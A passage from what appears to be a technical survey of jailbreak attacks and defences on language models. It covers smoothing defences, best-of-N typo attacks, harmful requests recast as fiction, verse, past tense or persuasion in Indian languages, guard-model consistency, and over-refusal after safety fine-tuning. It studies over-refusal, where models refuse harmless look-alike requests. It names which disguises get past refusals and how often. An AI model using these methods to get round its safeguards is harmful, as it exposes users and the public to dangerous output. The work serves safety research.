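and adding this up for every i from k upwards gives α, apart from a small correction for replacements that happen to match the original character. (Robey and colleagues misprint the first factor. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, give the correct form.) The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of which land in the suffix on average. If k is 8, α comes to about 0.8.

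Since the defence alters each copy independently, the copies behave like N flips of a biased coin. Any particular set of t copies defeats the attack, while the rest fail to, with probability α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), and there are C(N, t) such sets. The vote goes the right way if at least half of the copies defeat the attack, so

P(defence succeeds) = sum, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N, of C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t).

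Smoothing makes the model's most likely response even more likely, including when that response is harmful. For illustration, suppose N = 11, so that six copies form a majority. If each copy defeats the attack with probability 0.8, the vote is right about 98.8% of the time. Now suppose the attack is a fluent story that typos barely affect, and each copy defeats it with probability 0.05. The vote is then right only about 6 times in a million, while a single altered copy would have drawn a refusal one time in twenty.

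More copies don't help with such a story. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, prove that a smoothing defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

As N grows, the required α falls towards one half but never below it. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, though it is conservative for small N. With 11 copies and a target of 95%, the bound gives a required α of about 0.87, while computing the sum exactly gives 0.73.

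### Does the assumption hold?

Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that k-instability rarely holds in practice. They changed more and more characters in GCG suffixes and in PAIR's fluent prompts, using 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and the success rate decayed gradually instead of dropping to zero. For suffixes on Llama 2 with random swaps, the curve they fitted was

success rate after k changes = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

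which levels off at 1.3%.

They therefore relax the assumption to let the attack succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes. α is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance of hitting the suffix k times. In their worked example, a company accepts a success probability of ε = 5%. The attack's success rate falls to 5% at six changed characters, and ten copies are then enough to stop the attack at least 95% of the time.

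This is more realistic, but the calculation treats an average over many suffixes as if it described each one. Suppose 5% of suffixes still work after every change and the others stop working after any change. The average success rate after the changes is 5%, as the company wanted, but the vote fails on that 5% of suffixes however many copies it uses, and an attacker would look for those suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. Robey and colleagues did try an adaptive version of GCG, optimised against a simplified stand-in for SmoothLLM, and it worked no better than the ordinary one.

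Another certified defence, Erase-and-Check, doesn't depend on attacks being fragile. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes the version for suffixes. This version deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens, and runs a safety filter on the original prompt and each shortened one. If the filter flags any of them, the defence rejects the prompt. When an attacker has added a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the deletions leaves exactly the original request. The defence must therefore catch harmful requests with such suffixes at least as often as the filter catches harmful requests without them. The two filters its developers used caught 92% and 99% of harmful requests without suffixes.

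No optimised suffix within the length limit can get round this guarantee. But the guarantee covers only a recognisable harmful request with something added at the end. A story that spreads the request throughout its text has no such ending to delete. The method is also more likely to flag harmless prompts, because each shortened version gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm.

### Results against fluent jailbreaks

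Real fluent prompts were less robust to typos than the imaginary story. Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters altered in each copy. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5, and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. GCG's fell from 58% to 1% on Vicuna. Typos evidently break many of PAIR's prompts, though the guarantee does not specify which ones.

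Smoothing can also change the wording of a prompt instead of its spelling. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had a language model paraphrase, summarise, translate or otherwise transform each copy, then took the vote as before. A summary can drop the fictional frame that made a harmful request look acceptable. Their full method, SemanticSmooth, uses a small trained network to choose a suitable transformation for each prompt. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna 13B, and the last column shows how often the model met the explicit requirements in harmless instructions, such as writing only in lower case.

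| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, random swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| SmoothLLM, patches | 8% | 54% | 54% | 29.2% |
| Paraphrase only | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
| Summary only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% |

Random swaps stopped every suffix but reduced the model's score on harmless instructions by more than half, because they made some instructions unreadable. Scores on other tasks fell less. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when Robey and colleagues used patches covering 5% of the prompt and 20 copies. The defense also requires running the model N times, but even two copies with 10% of characters altered reduced GCG's success rate on Llama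 2 from 52% to between 3% and 11%, depending on the kind of change.

SemanticSmooth looks by far the best compromise in the table, but the test favoured it somewhat. Ji and colleagues had trained its selection network on other prompts from GCG, PAIR and the same collection of harmless instructions. The attack prompts in the table were also built against the undefended model. When the attacks ran directly against the defended model, PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests, compared with 76% under the same procedure without the defence, and AutoDAN succeeded on 42%, compared with 90%.

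Lin and colleagues combine the two approaches by adding random errors to each copy and then having a model rewrite it as normal text. If the vote is to answer, the system answers the original prompt, so the errors don't affect the reply. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score on harmless instructions fell only slightly, from 61.6% to 58.0%, whereas SmoothLLM lowered it to 31.3%. The defense stopped nearly all suffix attacks and cut PAIR's success rate from 32% to 10%. But AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several persuasive strategies, still succeeded on 38% of requests, down from 60%. The theorem behind the word "guaranteed" in the paper's title does not cover jailbreak prompts that still work after more than half of the rewrites.

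In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested these defences on six newer open models. They used 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public forums and collections, that nobody had adapted to any defence. Four of the models refused every prompt without a defence, and with smoothing the jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. The other two models were Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1.

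| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Smoothing by rewriting | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Smoothing by masking and refilling | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |

On average, neither SmoothLLM nor rewriting gave any protection. Pratap and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic as in the story example. Swapping a few letters doesn't change what a role-play means, so α is close to zero for a prompt that already works. The vote therefore gives the same result as the undefended model. Masking, which blanks out 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in, halved the rate on Granite but not on Phi-4.

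They also conclude that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, perhaps because noise weakens refusals that were already borderline. The evidence for this is weak. The rise from 24% to 38% is significant at the 5% level, but with 30 comparisons in the study, chance alone would produce one or two such results. Some of the variation also can't come from the defences. Erase-and-Check, as the paper describes it, only blocks prompts, yet the success rate on a DeepSeek model rose from 0% to 11% when it was in use.

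### Random changes and many tries

Typos can also get past a model's refusal. Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes answer a plainly harmful request if someone tries enough small random changes to its text. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 159 requests from *HarmBench*. Within 1,000 tries per request, GPT-4.1-mini gave at least one harmful answer to 92.6% of the requests, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 97.6%.

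The two properties overlap here, since a typo that turns a refusal into compliance shows a failure of perturbation robustness and is also a jailbreak. Some of the successful jailbreaks may come from the model's random choice of words instead of the typos, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

The arithmetic of many tries is simple. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

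1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p, the chance of a harmful answer on each try, is 1%. A tester who tries once has a 99% chance of seeing a refusal. If tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% over 100 tries and 99.3% over 500. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the independence assumption excludes attackers who learn from each failure, as PAIR does. The same calculation applies to ordinary use at scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may behave safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

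The success rate over a whole list of requests climbs more slowly than the formula suggests, because p differs between requests. The easy requests succeed early, and those that remain have a very small p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that for any single prompt, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but the average of that chance over many prompts follows a power law.

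A short test can therefore mislead in two ways. First, a request that resisted 100 tries may have a p of one in 500, but a tester who relies on the observed rate of zero will predict that it never succeeds. Feng and colleagues avoided this error by estimating how p varies across requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries to within 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for predictions that used the observed rates directly. Second, the ranking of attacks can change as the number of tries grows. Suffixes written by a model trained for that purpose beat random letter changes on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini but had fallen behind by the fifteenth.

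Repeated tries also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly marks one refusal in a thousand as harmful will report a success on 63% of requests after 1,000 tries each, even if the model refuses every time. With a second judge, the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 88.0% instead of 97.6%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both are far too high for a model that people regard as well protected.

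Smoothing should work well against this attack because the stable answer is the refusal. If each altered copy has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance that six or more of 11 copies do so is about 4 in 10 billion. An attacker who tries 1,000 times still has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. This calculation assumes every variation is equally weak. An attacker who found one that kept working after further random changes would get harmful answers from most of the copies and win the vote.

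## The same harmful request in another style, language or frame

Typos and suffixes leave the original request in place, but a user can also change nearly every word of it and keep the same aim. No reasonable set B(x) of small changes contains the new version, so perturbation robustness implies nothing about how a model will answer it. Literalist, the invented model that refuses misspelt harmful requests but answers reworded ones, fails on such rewrites, and some models from 2026 behave almost the same way.

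### Harmful requests as literature and scholarship

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on rewritten harmful requests. The requests came from AILuminate, a public safety test, and DeepSeek V3.2 recast them in five forms: a science-fiction tale, a piece of bureaucratic prose, a fragmented text, a theological dispute and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Each version came with a matching scholarly task, such as interpreting the text or analysing the plot, and a full answer would contain the harmful information. Each attack was a single message, not adapted to any particular model.

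The models gave harmful replies to 3.8% of the plain requests and about 55% of the recast ones. Attack success rates ranged from 36.8% for the memoir to 64.7% for the theological dispute. The table shows results for some of the models, with a separate column for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Model | All recast requests | Weapons requests only |
|---|---|---|
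| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 41.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 61.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 88.9% |

Moonshot AI had the largest gap of any developer. Its only model in the test, Kimi K2.5, answered recast requests at a rate 72.5 percentage points higher than plain ones, so it must have answered fewer than 2% of the plain ones. A tester who used only plain requests would have rated it one of the safer models. The two zeros for Claude are less certain than they look, because the percentages suggest that each model received only about 45 weapons requests, and a true success rate of up to 8% could produce no successes in a sample of that size.

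The scoring probably raised the figures for recast requests. Three language models judged each reply by majority vote, with instructions to mark it unsafe when in doubt. That rule makes little difference to a flat refusal of a plain request, but it matters for a long commentary on a theological dispute that touches on something dangerous. The judges also saw each reply without the request, so they couldn't check whether the reply served the original aim. But scoring can't explain the whole gap, since the same judges produced rates of 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% for Gemini 3 Flash.

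### Two explanations

Most later work on why such prompts succeed, including the benchmark, uses two explanations from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*.

Under competing objectives, the model's drive to follow instructions and continue text plausibly outweighs its training to refuse. Wei and colleagues trace this to the training objective itself. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, training increases

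average of [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of ln π(z).

Here r is the score that a reward model gives to reply y for prompt x, π is the model during training, π₀ is the same model before this stage, z is ordinary text, and β and γ are weights. Only r can reward a refusal, and it also rewards helpfulness. The term with β penalises π for departing from π₀. If π₀ would refuse a prompt one time in a million and π refuses it nine times in ten, the penalty for each refusal is 13.7β. An attacker can therefore look for prompts that π₀ would be very unlikely to refuse, for instance because the reply has to start with enthusiastic agreement.

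Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model understands a form of request that its safety training never covered. Pretraining uses a vast and varied body of text, while safety training uses a much smaller one. For example, a model may learn to read a text encoding from the web without being trained on examples of refusing encoded requests.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If an attack works because objectives compete, it should depend on the instruction that puts refusal in conflict with another objective, and it should stop working when that instruction changes. If it works because of mismatched generalisation, no such instruction is necessary. The attack should fail on a model too weak to interpret the unusual form, and adding examples of that form to safety training should fix the problem.

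Wei and colleagues tested prompts that restrict the wording of the reply and prompts that encode the request, using 32 harmful requests. When they told GPT-4 to avoid the usual language of refusal, it gave harmful replies to 25% of the requests, but when they reversed that instruction, it gave none. Requiring a cheerful opening produced harmful replies to 22%, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting, though these are only seven and two requests. Encoding both the request and the reply worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 but only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't make sense of the input.

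Encoding only the request succeeded on just 9% of requests with GPT-4. This suggests that the model often interpreted the encoded request well enough to refuse it, and that the readable start of its own reply helped it refuse. Real attacks can also combine the two mechanisms. The strongest combination in the experiment succeeded on 94% of requests, far more than any of its component attacks alone.

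Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve either problem. More capability doesn't remove the conflict in the objective, and it adds forms of request that safety training has to cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### A change of tense

Rewriting a harmful request in the past tense is an unusually clean test because it adds no role-play, encoding or extra instruction. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried up to 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 judged any reply harmful. They repeated the experiment in the future tense.

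| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The repeated tries account for only part of the effect, since a single past-tense version already worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The measured rate also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's final rate was 65% instead of 88%. These are still very high rates for such a simple change.

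Adversarial training had made R2D2 resistant to optimised suffixes, but almost every request got past it in either tense. This fits the earlier suspicion that R2D2 had learned to recognise the original wording of harmful requests. GPT-4o shows a similar contrast. Suffixes built on Vicuna succeeded on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, as scored by the Llama 3 judge, but on 47% of requests to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

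Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the result to mismatched generalisation. Their main evidence is that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests cut the attack's success rate on new requests from 74% to 24% or less, though the model also refused more harmless requests. Such a simple remedy shouldn't have worked so well if the cause were a conflict between two objectives that no training examples could reconcile.

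But the summaries of o1-preview's reasoning often included a warning that a past-tense request might be harmful, before the model treated it as a historical question and answered anyway. The model may therefore detect the harmful subject but not have learned to refuse when the request is in the past tense. A question about the past can also be a legitimate history question, so a helpful model has some reason to answer it. The o1 models' answers were also often too general to help an attacker much.

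These models are now old, but *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that past-tense wording also gets harmful pictures out of recent image generators.

### Unusual form or distracting task?

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark can't separate the two explanations by itself, because its prompts both change the form of the request and add a demanding task. Galisai and colleagues designed them to exploit both weaknesses. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory comes closer to changing form alone. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, turned 1,200 AILuminate requests into poems that ended with an instruction but didn't set an elaborate scholarly task. The attack success rate across 25 models rose from 8.1% to 43.1%.

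Five models took part in both experiments.

| Model | Plain requests | Verse | Humanities forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.8% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9% | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

Verse accounted for most of the increase in harmful responses from the two Llama models, which supports mismatched generalisation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B mostly withstood verse but often failed on the scholarly versions. One possible reason is that the scholarly task competed with refusal. Another is that the scholarly versions hide the harmful aim better than a poem does, which would also be mismatched generalisation. The two experiments also used somewhat different judges. A cleaner test would give models the recast text without the scholarly task, and the scholarly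 task with the request stated plainly.

The effect of model size is also mixed. Bisconti and colleagues found that smaller versions of GPT-5 answered fewer harmful poems (6.1% for the full model, 3.7% for mini and 1.5% for nano). They suggest that small models may fail to decode the metaphors, as mismatched generalisation predicts. But GPT-OSS-20B did worse than the larger GPT-OSS model in both experiments. On the humanities forms, Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse than the larger Opus 4.6 (25.5% against 15.6%), while GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4 (22.5% against 30.2%). Differences in safety training could easily hide any effect of comprehension.

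*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) provides better evidence on comprehension. It measured how well Claude models solve ordinary test questions under 28 kinds of jailbreak. More capable models could decode more of the disguised prompts and lost less accuracy. Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning, did better under jailbreaks than the older Sonnet 4.5 did on the plain questions. A stronger model will therefore give an attacker better help if its safety training misses one of these disguises.

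### Persuasion in four Indian languages

Andriushchenko and Flammarion believed that refusal training carries over between languages better than between tenses, because models represent the same idea similarly in different languages. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) put this to a harder test in *IndicSafeEval*. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite 300 harmful questions using six persuasion strategies, such as citing an authority or presenting the request as creative work, then translated the rewritten questions into Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Punjabi. All five target models were open, and two of them, Sarvam-M and Nanda, were built with Indian languages in mind. Nanda is trained mainly on Hindi and English.

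| Model | Bengali | Hindi | Marathi | Punjabi | Average gain over plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.7% | 75.3% | 74.6% | 64.0% | 31.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.0% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 73.5% | 39.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% | 71.6% | 71.1% | 65.1% | 11.0 points |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 74.7% | 68.7% | 70.5% | 67.3% | not given |
| Nanda 10B | 26.1% | 68.3% | 37.7% | 23.2% | not given |

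Persuasion raised the success rate for all three models that had a comparison with plain questions. Subtracting the gains from the rates with persuasion shows that these models already gave harmful replies to roughly 40% to 60% of the plain questions in Indian languages. Some of those replies aren't serious failures, because the questions include political lobbying and tailored financial advice, which many people wouldn't want a model to refuse. But persuasion added more than 60 percentage points in many comparisons involving illegal activity, malware and physical harm.

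Citing an authority was the most effective strategy, with an average success rate of 70.5%, and appealing to beliefs the listener supposedly already holds was the least effective, at 57.3%. These strategies give the model a reason to help, so the natural explanation for their success is competing objectives. Persuasive prompts in English succeeded 66.2% of the time, almost the same as in Bengali and Marathi, while the rate was higher in Hindi, at 72.3%, and lower in Punjabi, at 58.6%.

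The lower figure for Punjabi doesn't necessarily mean better safety. In one test on illegal activity, telling the model to answer Punjabi prompts in English raised the success rate from 68.9% to 82.2%. The model had evidently understood the prompts, but answering in Punjabi had limited the harm it could do. Nanda, by contrast, refused outright in 60% of Bengali cases but only 15% of Hindi ones, so it seems to refuse more readily in a language it handles less well.

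On a sample of 400 replies, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, counted 73% as successful jailbreaks, while human reviewers counted 67%. Most of the models are small, but Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini also failed on about 46% of the persuasive prompts about physical harm.

Some newer commercial models resist a single persuasive message much better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports success rates of 3.0% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Fable 5. The rate rose to 7.6% with Fable 5.1, so a newer release isn't always harder to persuade. Fixed disguises of the text worked in fewer than 0.2% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

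### Which models resisted

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tests 32 open models against 56 jailbreak techniques and concludes that reasoning ability and training methods matter more for resistance than size or architecture. It ranks GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS-120B as the three safest models.

This ranking is a weaker measure of resistance to rewording than it appears. For each model and set of requests, it uses the highest attack success rate across several settings. Some settings let the attacker write the first words of the model's reply, which raised success rates by 35 to 41 points on average, while adding similar text to the user's prompt raised them by only 3 to 5. The ranking therefore depends heavily on resistance to an attack that many chat services don't permit. Both GPT-OSS models later gave harmful replies to more than half of the requests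 in the humanities benchmark.

Reasoning helped models recover after an attacker had written the start of their reply. Against prompts reworded with the jailbreak techniques, it helped GPT-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air but made several Qwen3 models more vulnerable. Part of the apparent harm comes from the scoring, which counts a reply as unsafe if the model's private reasoning contains unsafe text, even when the final answer is a refusal. On one set of requests, four models produced unsafe content 16.3% of the time with reasoning and 9.3% without. Counting only final answers, the rate with reasoning was 10.8%.

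Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, often weakened refusal. After Llama 3.1 70B learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of one prompt attack against it rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. Larger models were more vulnerable in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families but less vulnerable in the Gemma family.

The developer again predicted attack success better than model size did. In the humanities benchmark, attack success rates ranged from 9% to 26% for Anthropic's three models and from 68% to 81% for Google's four. Some of that difference may come from filters outside the models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a filter on incoming prompts accounted for half of Claude Opus 5's refusals but none of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

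### Guard models and paraphrase

Developers often add a guard model, a separate model that checks prompts or replies for harmful content. A guard could catch a harmful reply however the user obtained it, provided its verdict depends on the reply's meaning. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this by paraphrasing replies and checking whether the verdict changed. This is a test of perturbation robustness, with paraphrases as the permitted changes. It suits a guard because a guard is a classifier, and a paraphrase of a harmful text should still be harmful.

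None of the six open guards was fully consistent across paraphrases. Each scores a reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a cutoff of 0.5. A paraphrase changed the verdict less than 1% of the time when the original reply was confidently rated safe, but when the original was confidently rated unsafe, at least one paraphrase was rated safe in 36% to 75% of cases.

Some of these changes may have been correct, because a paraphrase can soften a statement until it is no longer harmful. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept their meaning. When it was tested on sentence pairs that people had rated, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the researchers' standard for similarity. Accepting only its most confident judgements improves that figure.

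To make the guards more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned them to give all paraphrases of a reply nearly the same score. If the scores are p₁ to pₙ and the target is t, training reduces

(|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n.

Using the average score as the target made the guards more consistent partly by pushing them towards calling everything safe, much as Refuser is consistent because it refuses everything. So when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, the researchers chose a more cautious target, t, near the lower scores to keep the guard from learning from those outliers.

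The table shows how often paraphrases changed the verdict before and after this training. The last two columns are for styles the training did not include, such as legal language and imitation Shakespeare.

| Guard model | Ordinary paraphrases, average | New styles, original judged unsafe | New styles, original judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 58.3% → 37.0% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
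| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 84.9% → 27.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 20.0% → 16.7% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 27.3% → 16.7% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 42.3% → 18.2% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 54.6% → 25.0% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

Training reduced the changes for ordinary paraphrases by about 58% on average. It also made all six guards more likely to keep labelling unsafe replies as unsafe when the style changed, but three became more likely to flag restyled safe replies. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled replies rose slightly for five of the guards. ShieldGemma 9B became about twice as consistent, but its accuracy on that set rose only from 47.7% to 49.1%.

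## Fine-tuning on jailbreak prompts, and the cost to harmless requests

Training guard models on paraphrases made some of them flag more harmless text. Fine-tuning a chat model on jailbreak prompts can similarly make it refuse harmless requests. Many of these prompts put a harmful request inside a frame, such as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, and the training data pairs each prompt with a refusal. The model can fit these examples either by recognising the harmful request or by refusing anything that comes in a frame. In the second case, it would also refuse to help a novelist write a villain's monologue.

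### Mining a model's own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of each a model learns. They took prompts from WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreaks and of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. They had the model answer each of 5,000 jailbreaks 64 times, and three judge models marked every reply. The hardness of a prompt p is

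h(p) = (number of replies that at least two judges call harmful) / 64.

The training set included only prompts with 0 < h(p) < 1. If a jailbreak never works, the model has nothing to learn from it, and if it works all 64 times, there is no safe reply to copy. This left 2,388 prompts for Llama-3-8B and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B. For each prompt, the training target was one of the model's own safe replies.

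One version of each model was trained on the hardest half of its prompts, about 1,200 examples, and another on a random half. A control version was trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, again with the model's own answers.

Two more versions test a possible fix, which is to follow each jailbreak with a harmless look-alike, paired with a reply in which the model had helped. The jailbreaks and their order stay the same. The table shows the results on new prompts. Look-alikes A come from WildJailbreak and look-alikes B from a second collection, WildGuardMix.

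| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Look-alikes A refused | Look-alikes B refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| | hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| | random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| | hardest half + look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| | random half + look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
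| 3B | none | 20.1% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| | hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| | random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| | hardest half + look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| | random half + look-alikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

Training only on jailbreaks nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the models then refused most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. They also refused more plain harmless requests, and the smaller model refused more than half of these after training on its hardest prompts. The control versions refused only 3 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreak look-alikes than the original models did, so fine-tuning by itself wasn't the cause.

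Adding harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks to the fine-tuning data reversed part of the rise in refusals of harmless requests, but it raised attack success by 2 to 6 points. When these look-alikes were included, training on the hardest jailbreaks protected the model better than training on a random half of the jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse more look-alikes.

On the 8B model, the repair looks weaker when attack success is also measured on WildGuardMix. The original model's attack success rate was 3.2%. Training on the hardest half cut it to 0.3%, but the repair brought it back to 2.9%, and the version with a random half reached 4.4%. That version also refuses twice as many look-alikes as the original, so it is worse on both measures in this collection. Gupta and colleagues nonetheless describe all the repaired versions as well below the original on every safety test.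 They didn't try an adaptive attack, so the low success rates apply only to fixed prompts.

### Two kinds of error

Let w(r) be a request r placed inside a frame w. A good model refuses a harmful request h and its framed version w(h), and answers a harmless request b and its framed version w(b).

A model that refuses h but complies with w(h) makes a sensitivity error, since the frame alone changed its decision. Training on jailbreaks removed most of these errors. A model that refuses both w(h) and w(b) makes an invariance error, since it missed the change from harmful to harmless. If it complies with the bare request b, refusing w(b) is also a sensitivity error, since only the frame was added. The trained models had therefore not learned to ignore the frame, which now pushed them towards refusal instead of compliance.

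A simple measure of how well a model tells the two kinds of prompt apart is

share of look-alikes answered − attack success rate.

On WildJailbreak, the original 8B model scores 77.6 − 11.5 = 66 points. Training on the hardest half lowers this to 14, and the two repaired versions score 46 and 62. The corresponding scores for the 3B model are 66, 9, 30 and 41. By this measure, no version trained on jailbreaks separates harmful from harmless prompts better than its original model. Most of the apparent gain in safety came from the models refusing more often.

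The measure weights both errors equally, but a developer may reasonably fear a harmful answer far more than an unnecessary refusal. The number of unnecessary refusals incurred for each harmful answer prevented then depends on what share of users want something harmful. Suppose 1,000 users each send the 8B model one jailbreak-style prompt, and 50 of them want something harmful.

| Version of the 8B model | Harmful answers given | Harmless users refused | Extra refusals per harmful answer prevented |
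|---|---|---|---|
| original | 6 | 213 | |
| hardest half | 1 | 796 | 124 |
| hardest half + look-alikes | 3 | 466 | 79 |
| random half + look-alikes | 4 | 285 | 40 |

(The last column is calculated from unrounded figures.) If half of the 1,000 users were malicious, training on the hardest half would cause only about 6.5 extra refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. But most users don't write in this style. Among 1,000 users with plain harmless requests, refusals would rise from 45 to 320, and there would still be 143 after the repair with the same jailbreaks.

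### Why harmless wording becomes a reason to refuse

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. The researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harm from each prompt, so that a question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving them legally. A version of Llama 3 with its original refusal behavior removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, as well as 96% of loose paraphrases that dropped many of the original details.

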